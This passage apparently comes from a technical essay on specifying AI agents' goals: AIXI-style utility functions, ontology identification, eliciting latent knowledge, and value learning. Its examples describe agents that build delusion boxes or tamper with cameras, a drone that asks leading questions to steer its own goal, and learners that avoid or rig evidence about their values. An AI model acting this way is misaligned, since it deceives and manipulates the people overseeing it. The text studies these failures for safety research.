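The score of 0.1 for taping depends on both what the designers want and what the robot believes. If we swap the weights, so that B has 0.9 and A has 0.1, taping scores 0.9 and the robot tapes. Its goal is the same, but it now believes that taping will probably clean the room, and it would be right to tape if that were true. The two actions tie when its belief in B is 0.8.

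It is hard to separate probabilities from values by reading only the finished goal. A score of 0.1 could mean that taping has a 10% chance of producing something worth 1, or that it is certain to produce something worth 0.1.

The mixture causes trouble when beliefs change for reasons that don't appear in the history. Suppose the designers compute the table with the original weights, then learn that B is true and build this into the robot's world model. If the goal is about the room, the robot now tapes, because taping is certain to clean the room and cleaning works only 80% of the time. If the goal is the finished table, taping still scores 0.1 and the robot still cleans. Both hypotheses predict the same images, so adding B to the world model changes none of the robot's predictions, and the table goal depends on nothing else. The designers therefore have to recompute the table whenever they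 replace the prior. Kosoy keeps the hidden reward instead of its expected value because of the same problem.

For AIXI, the weights come from the lengths of programs, which depend on the programming language. This usually matters little for prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that changing the language, or universal machine, changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant. But A and B make the same prediction errors, so observations can't correct a bad weighting between them. Suppose that these are the only two hypotheses. If the language makes A three bits shorter, A has eight times the weight of B, taping scores 1/9, and the robot cleans. If it makes B three bits shorter, taping scores 8/9 and the robot tapes. The robot switches once B is more than two bits shorter than A.

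Mennen's original agent depends on the language in the same way, because it chooses the same actions. The translation only moves the dependence from the agent's beliefs into its goal.

If the robot can get more evidence, the score may no longer depend on the prior. Suppose it can peel off the tape in a second cycle and look at the room. Seeing a clean room rules out A, so the history scores 1, while seeing a dirty room rules out B, so the history scores 0. These scores hold for any prior that gives some weight to each hypothesis. Before looking, the robot still expects 0.1 from taping under the original weights, because it assigns only a 10% chance to finding the room clean.

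### What the division costs

The translated goal divides by AIXI's mixture of environments, which is uncomputable. Heinisch pointed out that the goal can lose the useful property of being enumerable as a result. A function is enumerable if some program produces estimates that never fall and that converge on the true value. Leike and Hutter (2015) call such functions lower semicomputable in *On the Computability of AIXI*. AIXI's mixture is enumerable because the computation keeps finding programs that fit the history and adding their weights to the total, so each estimate is a lower bound on the true value.

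A ratio of two such totals gives no guaranteed minimum. In the robot example, suppose the computation finds B first. The estimated score for taping is then $0.1/0.1 = 1$. When the computation finds A, the estimate falls to $0.1/1 = 0.1$, and another program might raise it again.

The ratio is still limit computable, so the estimates eventually settle on the right value. Leike and Hutter show that dividing one limit-computable function by another preserves this property if the denominator is never zero. They also argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because an ordinary computer can't approximate anything harder. The translated goal meets that standard if the environment-specific utilities are enumerable. Heinisch still tentatively preferred to keep those utilities, because they leave the goal enumerable.

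The agent can work around this loss because it doesn't have to do the division. Its planning formula multiplies $u(h)$ by the total in $u(h)$'s denominator, so the two cancel. The agent can work directly with the numerator, which is enumerable if the environment-specific utilities are enumerable and never negative. Wyeth and Hutter use a similar shortcut for their version of AIXI. Bayesian updating often destroys lower semicomputability there too, but the agent can choose its actions by maximising the unnormalised value of the histories that continue the current one.

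The division is a problem mainly for a designer who wants the translated goal as a separate object, for instance to inspect it or give it to a standard learning algorithm. Even a computable version may be impractical. Kosoy warns that the translation makes the reward function more complex, so a general-purpose algorithm that ignores its special structure might need much more computation.

The translation can cause another problem if the agent has no final cycle. Wyeth and Hutter guarantee an optimal policy for utility functions that are continuous over histories, and the translation can make a continuous utility function discontinuous. Suppose the robot tapes its lens in the first cycle and may peel off the tape at any later time. Its goal is worth 1 if the taping cleaned the room and 0 if it didn't, and nothing it does afterwards changes this. We can score an endless history by the value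 that the posterior average approaches. If the robot never peels off the tape, the history scores 0.1. If it peels off the tape and sees a clean room, the history scores 1, whether this happens at cycle 1,000 or cycle 1,000,000. The later this happens, the longer the history matches the one with no peeling, but its score stays at 1 instead of approaching 0.1, so the utility function is not continuous.

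The original goal doesn't have this problem because the score for taping is fixed under each hypothesis, so later actions can't make it jump. Mennen's continuity condition therefore holds, and his theorem still guarantees a best policy. The lemma's term-by-term argument is safest when the agent has a fixed final cycle.

### When a goal is well specified

Heinisch also used environment-specific utilities to argue that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function won't build a delusion box. She imagined designers who give high scores to sequences of actions that they think lead to the rescue of a damsel in distress. But the agent is much more likely to rescue a princess by playing Super Mario. The designers' mistake was to consider only a heroic rescue as the source of such a history. By the formula in the first lemma, the score should also reflect the probability that the history came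 from a video game.

The argument considers a single action $a^*$, available only in the last cycle, that builds a delusion box in some environments and does something else in the others. Let $D$ be the set of environments in which it builds the box. Heinisch assumes that the designers have identified all of these environments and set $u_\nu$ to 0 for every history in which the agent takes $a^*$ in one of them. If $h$ is now the history before the last cycle, the agent prefers $a^*$ to every other action $a$ exactly when

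$$\sum_{\nu \notin D} w_\nu \sum_o \nu(h a^* o)\, u_\nu(h a^* o) \;>\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \sum_o \nu(h a o)\, u_\nu(h a o)$$

The left side contains only environments where $a^*$ is not a delusion box. So the agent takes $a^*$ only if it has enough to gain in those environments to make up for scoring nothing in $D$.

This is weaker than the lemma as stated. In the robot example, $D$ contains only A, and taping already scores 0 there. With 0.9 of the weight on B, the robot tapes. If A is true, the robot has built a delusion box despite having a well-specified goal, because it was wrong about what the tape would do. The argument shows that the agent won't value the box for its false images, but the agent may still build one.

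The score for using a delusion box also has to be low compared with the other scores, so 0 is safe only if no outcome scores less. If the designers score a clean room as 0 and a dirty room as −1, which expresses the same preference as before, cleaning is worth −0.2 on average. If they still assign 0 to taping under A, then taping is worth 0 under both hypotheses, and the robot tapes instead of cleaning.

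Limiting the box to the last cycle hides another difficulty. If the robot could tape its lens in cycle 3 of a hundred, the designers would have to score every history that might follow. Giving all those histories 0 would discourage taping, but if the robot taped its lens by mistake and believed A, it would then have no reason to remove the tape and clean the room.

The assumption that the designers can identify every environment in $D$ is the most demanding. AIXI's candidates include every program, and nothing marks the ones that contain a delusion box. Identifying almost all of them may not be enough. Suppose the designers give taping the correct score but forget that the robot can point its camera at a poster of a spotless room, so they give the resulting image a score of 1. The robot then expects 1 from the poster, 0.8 from cleaning and 0.1 from taping, so it chooses the poster. The objection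 to imperfect penalties in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* therefore also applies when the designers write the penalties separately for each environment.

The designers don't need a list of delusion boxes if they can find the room inside each program. Taping scored 0 under A because the room stayed dirty, and nobody had to classify the tape as a delusion box. If the designers can't find the room, it is hard to see how they could recognise the programs in which the robot's images misrepresent the room.

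## Naming things in a world model that is learned

A designer who wants the robot to value a clean room has to write the goal before the robot has learned anything, so she can't say which part of its world model will stand for the room. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely, so she can program the model herself and write the utility function in terms of it. In the physical world, she knows a good deal, but the environment is too complex for her to program a model of it in advance. If she knows nothing about the environment, Hibbard considers a model-based utility function impossible.

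He adds that total ignorance is a problem for every other kind of goal too. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't choose a good function of the agent's observations. Rewards don't avoid the problem, because a designer who knows that some signal accurately indicates what the agent should do already knows something important about the environment.

To refer to things in the physical world, Hibbard uses descriptions that the agent matches to parts of its learned model. A description of John Smith might include his name, address, physical appearance and some photographs. The utility function could then be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent may revise the match as it keeps learning.

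Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching exist but does not describe them. If the learned model in his first test had contained two unobserved variables, the description "the variable that is not observed" would have fit both. Photographs of John Smith have a similar weakness because they also fit a waxwork of him.

### Equal predictions, different contents

Matching would be easier if all accurate models contained the same things, but they needn't. Suppose an agent watches a lamp that flashes red or white. One program picks a number between 0 and 1 at random before the first flash, and makes every flash red with that probability. Another keeps an imaginary urn, which starts with one red ball and one white ball. For each flash it draws a ball, shows its colour, and puts it back with an extra ball of the same colour. After $n$ flashes, $k$ of them red, both programs give the next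 flash the same probability of being red:

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The two programs therefore assign the same probability to every possible sequence of flashes, so no observation will favour one over the other. But the first program contains a fixed bias, while the second contains a growing collection of balls. If the designer's goal refers to the lamp's bias, nothing on the second program's work tape corresponds to that bias.

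In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) associate this problem with the philosopher W. V. Quine. A model's latent variables are the quantities, such as the bias and the contents of the urn, that it uses to explain observations.

AIXI favours programs only for being short, which doesn't guarantee that their latent variables will be recognisable. As Abram Demski explains in *Condensation* (2025), the shortest program for some data could be an incomprehensible mess rather than the beautiful scientific theory people often imagine. The information about the dust might be scattered across the whole work tape, mixed up with information about everything else.

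Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, calls it ontology identification to find, inside a model, the things a goal refers to. His example is the unusually precise goal of making as much diamond as possible, scored by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms and adding up the count over time. To apply this score, we have to find the carbon atoms given only a Turing machine and a history of actions and observations.

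The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* removes most other difficulties from the same example. Its diamond maximiser has unlimited computing power, runs behind a Cartesian boundary and never meets another agent like itself. The designer still may not know what our universe is fundamentally made of. Soares similarly notes that physics looked Newtonian to scientists in past centuries. He finds it plausible that any detailed model of our world contains something roughly corresponding to atoms, but in a quantum model the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases.

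Mennen's utility function has to give a value to every program, including those with unfamiliar physics. According to *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, it isn't obvious what sort of mathematical object a utility function for all possible universes should take as input. Mennen chose programs and actions, which settles the form of the input but doesn't help the designer find the diamond in it.

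### Carrying a goal from one model to another

One approach is to write the goal for a model the designer understands and then translate it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal no longer has a clear meaning after it replaces its model with a better one. He calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may not include atoms.

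His method covers models with finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. De Blanc looks for a translation $\phi$ that turns each new state $s$ into a probability distribution over old states $s'$. The new utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

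$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$$

He also looks for a translation in the opposite direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it needn't be an exact inverse. With a good pair of translations, either model can do the other's work. The agent can predict the result of an action directly in the new model. It can also translate its present state into the old model, predict there, and translate the result back. The two answers should be as close as possible, and the models should also agree about observations. De Blanc measures the gaps with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and chooses the pair that minimises the total:

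$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

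In the best of ten computer searches, the two cells at each end of the new corridor translated to the two cells at the same end of the old one. The new middle cell translated to the old second and third cells with about equal probability. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as we would expect.

The translation can't be perfect, because four cells can't fully reproduce the behavior of five. When the agent steps right from the second cell of the new corridor, it arrives in the third. Translating this step through the old model gives the third cell a probability of only 28%, and the fourth 72%.

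"The right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place in the old corridor but are different places in the new one, and the original goal doesn't determine which the agent should prefer. De Blanc finds the right end most plausible, though he allows that the agent might stand one step short of it. The choice is harder for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. Whether that is right depends on why the designer wanted the third cell.

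De Blanc requires $\phi$ to depend only on how the states behave, not on their labels. This makes sense for a learned model, whose labels would mean nothing to the designer, but it means the method can't distinguish states that behave alike. If dust under the sofa never affects anything else, we can swap the clean and dusty states without changing the total, so the translation may give the dusty room the clean room's utility.

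He describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. Still, it suggests how a designer might obtain something like Mennen's $u$ without inspecting every program. She could write a utility function for one model and have a fixed procedure translate it to all the others before turning on the agent.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers many problems of varying difficulty, and that one large group of them concerns granularity. The corridor belongs to this group because the new model just has more cells of a familiar kind.

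### Alice's fourth dimension

A new model can also contain a different kind of state. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger imagine that Alice, who has a utility function over states of a three-dimensional world, learns that the world has four dimensions. She might think she now has infinite utility, because a four-dimensional world contains infinitely many three-dimensional ones. But her utility function only accepts three-dimensional states, so applying it to a four-dimensional state is what programmers call a type error. Her utility is infinite only if she should value a four-dimensional state by adding up the utilities of all its three-dimensional slices, which her original goal doesn't require.

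A finite example shows how much depends on the rule Alice adopts. Suppose there are just two slices, her own, worth 10, and another, worth 2. She could add up their values, average them, or count only the value of her own slice.

| Rule | Both slices exist | Only Alice's slice exists |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 10 |
| Own slice | 10 | 10 |

If Alice could destroy the other slice, she would leave it alone under the sum, destroy it under the average, and be indifferent under the last rule. The rules agree in a world with one slice, so we could not determine which one to use even from a complete record of what Alice wanted before her discovery.

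Xu and Hubinger think Alice might get confused and start reasoning about what utility function she should have. They represent this by making her goal conditional on her world model. She has one utility function over three-dimensional states given that the world has three dimensions, and switches to another if she learns that it doesn't. They describe such agents as resistant to ontological crises.

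This removes the type error, but the designer of an artificial Alice must now also specify what the agent should value under each world model it might adopt, or how it should work that out. Xu and Hubinger point out that humans could still act after discovering that they were made of atoms, and that AI systems might be equally robust to such changes. But an agent can keep acting competently after a change of ontology while no longer pursuing what its designer wanted.

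### The pointers problem

Getting an AI system to pursue a person's goals requires connecting her model of the world to its own. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats the person as an ideal Bayesian agent behind a Cartesian boundary, so human irrationality plays no part in the difficulty. Her utility depends mostly on latent variables in her model, such as trees, cars and the happiness of other people. She wants those people to be happy, not just to believe that they are. She will never meet or even think about some of them, but her model can still cover them because it can store general rules and work out the details only when she needs them.

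Suppose someone values the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to be happy in reality, but there are none, so it's unclear what an AI should do for her. Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in her world model, if any do, and what "correspond" means.

If the AI uses the person's model, it will repeat her mistakes about the world, but if it uses a better model of its own, her utility function may have nothing to apply to.

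Asking her to judge outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. He ranks worlds low if their pictures include mass graves, but he doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that he prefers genocides that stay out of the news. It could describe its possible actions instead, but then he would have to predict their effects. Some actions might not fit into his model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern thinker's model.

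One reply is that the AI should adopt the person's prior along with her utility function, so that it needs no translation. Because human beliefs are often badly wrong, defenders of this idea mean the prior that people would endorse on reflection, together with people's own ways of revising a concept when something they value turns out not to exist. An AI with that prior could still outperform the person by observing and computing more. But it would first have to learn how people want to revise their concepts, and people have never had to decide how to revise most of the concepts that a very different model would undermine.

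For a simple case, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines exactly what a translation is. An ontology here is a function that turns each course of events $\xi$ into a list of numbers, one for each feature. If $\hat\lambda$ is the AI's ontology and $\lambda$ the person's, a linear ontology translation is a linear function $\Psi$ such that

$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi) \quad \text{for every } \xi$$

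If the robot's model has separate features for dust and stains, and its owner thinks only about total dirt, $\Psi$ adds the two. If the model has no feature for stains, and no combination of other features tracks them, no such $\Psi$ exists. The definition specifies what to look for, but we can check the equation only for events where we already know the person's features.

### A translator or a simulator

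In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study what happens when designers try to train a system to do the translation. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. An AI controls the building using a predictor, which predicts what the camera will show under a given plan. The AI looks for plans whose predicted videos people approve of. Some of those plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

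To predict the faked video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. The designers therefore add a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases:

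- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video and gives that as its answer.

Their answers differ once the tampering is too sophisticated for people to detect. If a thief has the diamond but the video still shows it, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". An AI that relied on the simulator would again have a reason to tape a photograph over the lens. Training may also favour the simulator, because it reproduces any mistakes in the human answers, while the translator is penalised for correcting them.

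Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that avoids the simulator, and for each proposal they try to construct a case where it fails. One proposal is to search for the changes to people's own world model that most improve its predictions, so that people could label harder cases. But the improved model may have no variables for diamonds or robbers, in which case people could use it to predict images but not to answer the question.

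Another option is to penalise complex reporters, since the simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a definition of each concept. However, those definitions may get longer as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same size. Penalising computation time is more promising. The predictor has already computed what is happening, and the translator may be able to reuse that work, whereas the simulator has to carry out the human model's reasoning. This advantage could disappear if the reasoning that training requires is too easy.

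The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, later ran a prize for proposals. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses this state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video, then describes that world. Its answers vary but give no information about the diamond.

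These counterexamples show only that a method can fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal after a single failure because they want a method that works in the worst case. They consider a deep disagreement about physics unlikely in practice, and worry more that a model will do some of its thinking in ways that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions. In 2021 they were unsure whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty.

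### When every hypothesis is false

If Mennen's $u$ already gave the right value to every program, the agent would never have an ontological crisis, because it would have a utility for whichever program turned out to be true. But this requires the true program to be among the candidates, and none of AIXI's candidates can describe a world that contains AIXI. Real agents have a similar problem because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, their models have to fit inside the world.

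Soares shows that simply shrinking the set of candidates doesn't help. Suppose an agent considers only programs that run for at most $t$ steps between one observation and the next. To go through them all, the agent has to run for more than $t$ steps. Any world that contains the agent must run for at least as long, so the agent assigns that world probability zero.

Such an agent has to work with approximations. It keeps the ones that predict its observations, whether or not they give the right utilities. This is the most serious objection to utility functions over programs, because it applies even if $u$ would assign the true world exactly the right utility.

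Suppose the cleaning robot can only run fast programs. A program can save time by computing only what the camera is pointing at, as many video games do. Such a program might predict every image correctly as long as the robot never looks under the sofa. If the robot sweeps the dust there, the program stops computing it. There is then no dust on the work tape, so the utility function assigns the room the maximum score. A robot that searches for high-scoring plans is likely to find the plan of sweeping dust under the sofa.

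We could reply by assuming that programs with similar predictions have similar utilities, but that is what is in doubt. Kosoy's restriction on rewards makes the assumption more reasonable, because a program that predicts almost correctly what the agent would observe under every policy would then get the reward almost right too. The program that drops the dust fails this test, because it is wrong about what the robot would see under the sofa. But the robot can check a program only against the results of what it has actually done, so the reply works only if the robot explores. The reply also doesn't cover goals about things that no policy could reveal.

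The designer could also admit only hypotheses that come with a translation into her own model. Her model would leave many details open, and each hypothesis would fill them in differently, but each would have to specify where the dust was. The utility function would then always have something to apply to. But the agent couldn't adopt a model that had no place for the designer's categories, however accurate that model was.

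### When accurate models must share a concept

The designer's task would be much easier if accurate models tended to contain the same concepts anyway. Wentworth and Lorell think that in practice they largely do. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things that words might refer to. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can interpret, and researchers have successfully merged parts of different networks.

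Their paper asks when such agreement is guaranteed. Two agents give the same probabilities to a pair of observable variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent also has a latent variable $\Lambda$ that accounts for all the dependence between the two:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(x_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The first agent wants to be sure that its latent variable is a function of the other agent's, whatever the other agent uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds exactly when someone could also work out the first agent's variable from either observable alone, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. They call such a variable a natural latent, and the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can work out the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about a distant chunk from the details of this one.

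The condition is sufficient because the other agent's latent variable must capture everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, including the value of a natural latent. It is necessary because the other agent could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as its latent variable, since each trivially accounts for the dependence. The first agent's variable therefore has to be a function of each. A version of the theorem also holds when the conditions are only approximately true.

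Part of this result applies to the lamp. In two batches of a thousand flashes, the same colour will be in the majority both times about 98% of the time, so either batch nearly determines which colour it is. The dependence between the batches is explained by the bias in one program and by the contents of the urn after the first batch in the other. The theorem implies that the bias and the urn's contents must each nearly determine the majority colour, and they do. A designer could therefore write a goal about the more common colour without knowing which program the agent would learn. She has no such guarantee for a goal about the exact bias, because a batch gives only a rough estimate of it.

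Natural latents don't always exist, and they may not include what the designer cares about. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are sets of camera images, an exact natural latent is a function of the images, so it has the same value in a clean room and in a dusty room that looks the same. For the latent to depend on the dust, the observables would have to include things outside the camera's view, and the designer and the robot would already have to agree on those.

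Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, obtain a different guarantee by comparing classes of data. They can identify the hidden concepts if the classes are diverse enough, without assuming the kind of concept or the form of the process that generates the data. They can still give guarantees for some of the concepts if only some of the comparisons are informative. This gives a designer a reason to train the robot on many different kinds of room.

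Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, the subject of Demski's post, also aims to show that good models share their concepts. It looks for a description that makes questions easy to answer, rather than the shortest one. Demski compares it to an information desk with a set of notebooks. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook relevant to any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

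Suppose visitors ask about fluid mechanics, population dynamics or both. Each subject needs 30 pages of its own, and both need the same 50 pages on differential equations.

| Arrangement | Pages for one question | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|
| One large notebook | 110 | 110 |
| Two notebooks, each with the shared pages | 80 | 160 |
| Three notebooks, one for the shared pages | 80 | 110 |

The third arrangement is never worse than the others, and it makes differential equations a separate concept. Eisenstat proved that any two arrangements close enough to the ideal contain approximately equivalent latent variables. Two agents who organise the same information well can therefore translate between their concepts. The theorem assumes the information can be organised this well, which isn't always true.

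*Condensation and relevance* explains that both condensation and natural latents also assume the agents already agree about a few "given variables". In the notebook story, these are the questions that visitors may ask. If all the questions are about camera images, the theorem covers only the concepts that help to answer them. The designer could add a question about how much dust is under the sofa, but she and the robot would first have to agree on what the question refers to.

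## Goals learned through the input channel

If a designer can't say in advance which part of the robot's world model will represent dust, she might let the robot learn its goal from people by asking them questions, watching them, or collecting their ratings. The robot would start out unsure what to value and become more confident as evidence came in. But this evidence has to come through the interface like any other observation, and the robot's actions affect what it observes.

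### An agent that is unsure of its goal

*Learning What to Value* calls an agent of this kind a value learner. The designer supplies a pool of utility functions and a rule, $P(U \mid h)$, which gives the probability that $U$ is the right one after history $h$. The rule is her account of what counts as evidence about the goal. If $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is a complete history that might follow it, the agent takes the action

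$$\arg\max_a \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h')\, U(h')$$

The first sum averages over possible futures and the second over possible goals. Xu and Hubinger's conditional agent uses only the most probable utility function, but this agent uses all of them. It weights each one by the probability it would assign to it at the end of each future, rather than the probability it assigns now.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery adds 1 to the drone's score and checking where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges its options by the beliefs it will have after checking, checking gives an expected score of 0.9, so it checks and delivers the sandwich to the right place. If it judged them by its present beliefs, either destination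 would have an expected score of 0.5 even after it had learned where the customer was, so checking would only lower its expected score to 0.4.

The post also notes that the second sum depends only on the complete history. Once the designer has fixed $P(U \mid h)$, the value learner is therefore an agent with an ordinary history-based goal.

### Steering the evidence

A value learner can't improve its score by rewriting the memory that stores its beliefs, because $P(U \mid h)$ is a fixed mathematical rule. The learner can still influence which history $h$ occurs.

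The drone in the post has no reason to mislead anyone, but a small change gives it one. Suppose a correct delivery to the office next door scores 1, while a correct delivery to the customer's home across town scores only 0.4 because the sandwich arrives cold. Asking doesn't lower the score, and the designer's rule treats the customer's answer as conclusive. If the customer is equally likely to be at either place, an honest question gives an expected score of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. But if the drone asks "You're at work, right?" and the customer is too busy to disagree, the answer is always yes, and the drone can expect a score of 1 even though it will take the sandwich to an empty office half the time.

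*Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing agents that learn goals through their input channel by asking whether they would benefit from a magic button that rewrote people's brains. Even a system that only learns to flag pictures of the number 9 could benefit, and so fail the test, because its actions can affect the people who teach it what to flag.

An agent may also avoid evidence about its values. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which value is right. It has already worked out that they will say "cake". It doesn't ask, because it would then value only cake and bake one, for a score of 1, whereas if it stays undecided it can cause three deaths, for a score of $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. If it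 could make three cakes or one death, it would be eager to ask, even if it had to give up some utility to do so.

### A condition on expected belief

Both agents can predict which way an action will move their beliefs about the goal. We can remove this kind of steering by requiring that, whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows, its expected future belief in each goal equals its present belief:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[P(U \mid h')\big] = P(U \mid h)$$

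Armstrong calls this the conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn, since its belief may rise or fall a great deal, but the expected change has to be zero.

Bayesian beliefs about facts obey the same rule automatically. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives the example that deciding to look inside the fridge shouldn't tell me whether there is milk in it, although seeing the milk should. Beliefs about goals don't have to obey the rule, because the designer writes $P(U \mid h)$ separately from the agent's predictions. The drone is certain that its leading question will get a yes, but it still updates its beliefs about its goal when it gets that answer.

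*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example that can either meet or violate the condition. A child chooses between becoming a banker, worth 10 if banking is the right goal, and becoming a doctor, worth 1 if medicine is. The child asks one parent and adopts the goal that parent names.

Suppose first that the parents always agree and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". Whichever parent the child asks, its belief in banking will go to 1 or 0 with equal probability. The expected belief is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, the same as before asking. The expected reward is 5.5 either way, so the child has no reason to prefer asking one parent over the other.

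Now suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It will assign probability 1 to banking if it asks its mother and 0 if it asks its father, so the condition fails. Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father to a reward of 1, so the child asks its mother and in effect chooses its own goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if it meets the condition, which they state for the average of the possible reward functions, and *riggable* if it doesn't. A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse by every goal it might adopt. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point, the child still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Yet asking the father would have given a banker 10 points instead of 9, and a doctor 1 instead of 0. Armstrong and colleagues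 prove that an agent that optimises an unriggable process never makes a choice that is worse by every possible goal, while any riggable process leads to such a choice after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

### When the average is not enough

The condition can hold while the agent reverses everything it was supposed to learn. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss determines which colour an agent will play in a game of chess. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its goal is for white to win, and if it lands tails, the same applies to black. Before the toss, the agent can use a switch that swaps the two goals but not the colours.

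With or without the switch, the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the goal that white wins, so the process is unriggable. But if it uses the switch, its goal will always be for its opponent to win. Since it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win, the agent uses the switch.

Armstrong had found a similar problem in 2015. He imagined that the agent would learn which of cakes and deaths it could make more of, and that a reliable source would tell it that the harder option was the moral one. This information favours neither goal on average, but the agent would avoid it, because it could then expect a score of only 1 instead of 1.5. He therefore proposed that the condition should also hold given any fact $F$:

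$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(U \mid F, a)\big] = P(U \mid F) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The stronger condition rules out the chess switch because, given that the coin lands heads, the probability that white should win is 1 without the switch and 0 with it. Armstrong acknowledged that he didn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

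### Letting the environment settle the goal

We could instead design the learning process so that the agent's actions have no influence on which goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. The designer specifies how probable each goal is in each environment $q$, and the agent learns about its goal only by learning which environment it is in:

$$P(U \mid h) = \sum_q P(U \mid q)\, P(q \mid h)$$

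The child's questions have this form if its parents always agree, but not if all four combinations of answers are equally likely, even though that case is unriggable. If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain that banking is right, so banking must be right in every environment where she would say so. Likewise, medicine must be right in every environment where the father would say "doctor". These requirements conflict in environments where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor".

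Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process leads to the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one over a large enough set of environments. This offers limited reassurance because it also applies to the chess agent. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from choosing its goal, but the goal is only as good as the designer's $P(U \mid q)$.

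#### Direct learning

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. One is direct learning, in which the intended goal is a fixed but hidden fact and the agent learns about it by applying Bayes' theorem to what people say or do. The designer has to specify how probable each piece of evidence is, given the intended goal and the agent's own actions.

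This fixes the drone if the designer gets those probabilities right. The customer says yes to the leading question whether she is at home or at work, so the drone would learn nothing from her answer and would still give each place a probability of 0.5. Its best option would then be to fly to the office for an expected score of $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, which is less than the 0.7 it can expect from an honest question.

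The agent can't learn these probabilities from data alone, because it never observes the intended goal. Designers often assume that people act more or less rationally in pursuit of what they want, but Everitt and colleagues note that this assumption fails for evidence the agent has tampered with. If the designer wrongly assumed that people answer leading questions honestly, the drone would expect to gain nothing extra by asking one, but it might still ask one and believe the answer. Even with the right probabilities, the agent has an incentive to get more informative evidence, and it might forcefully interrogate people to do so.

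#### What people would have said

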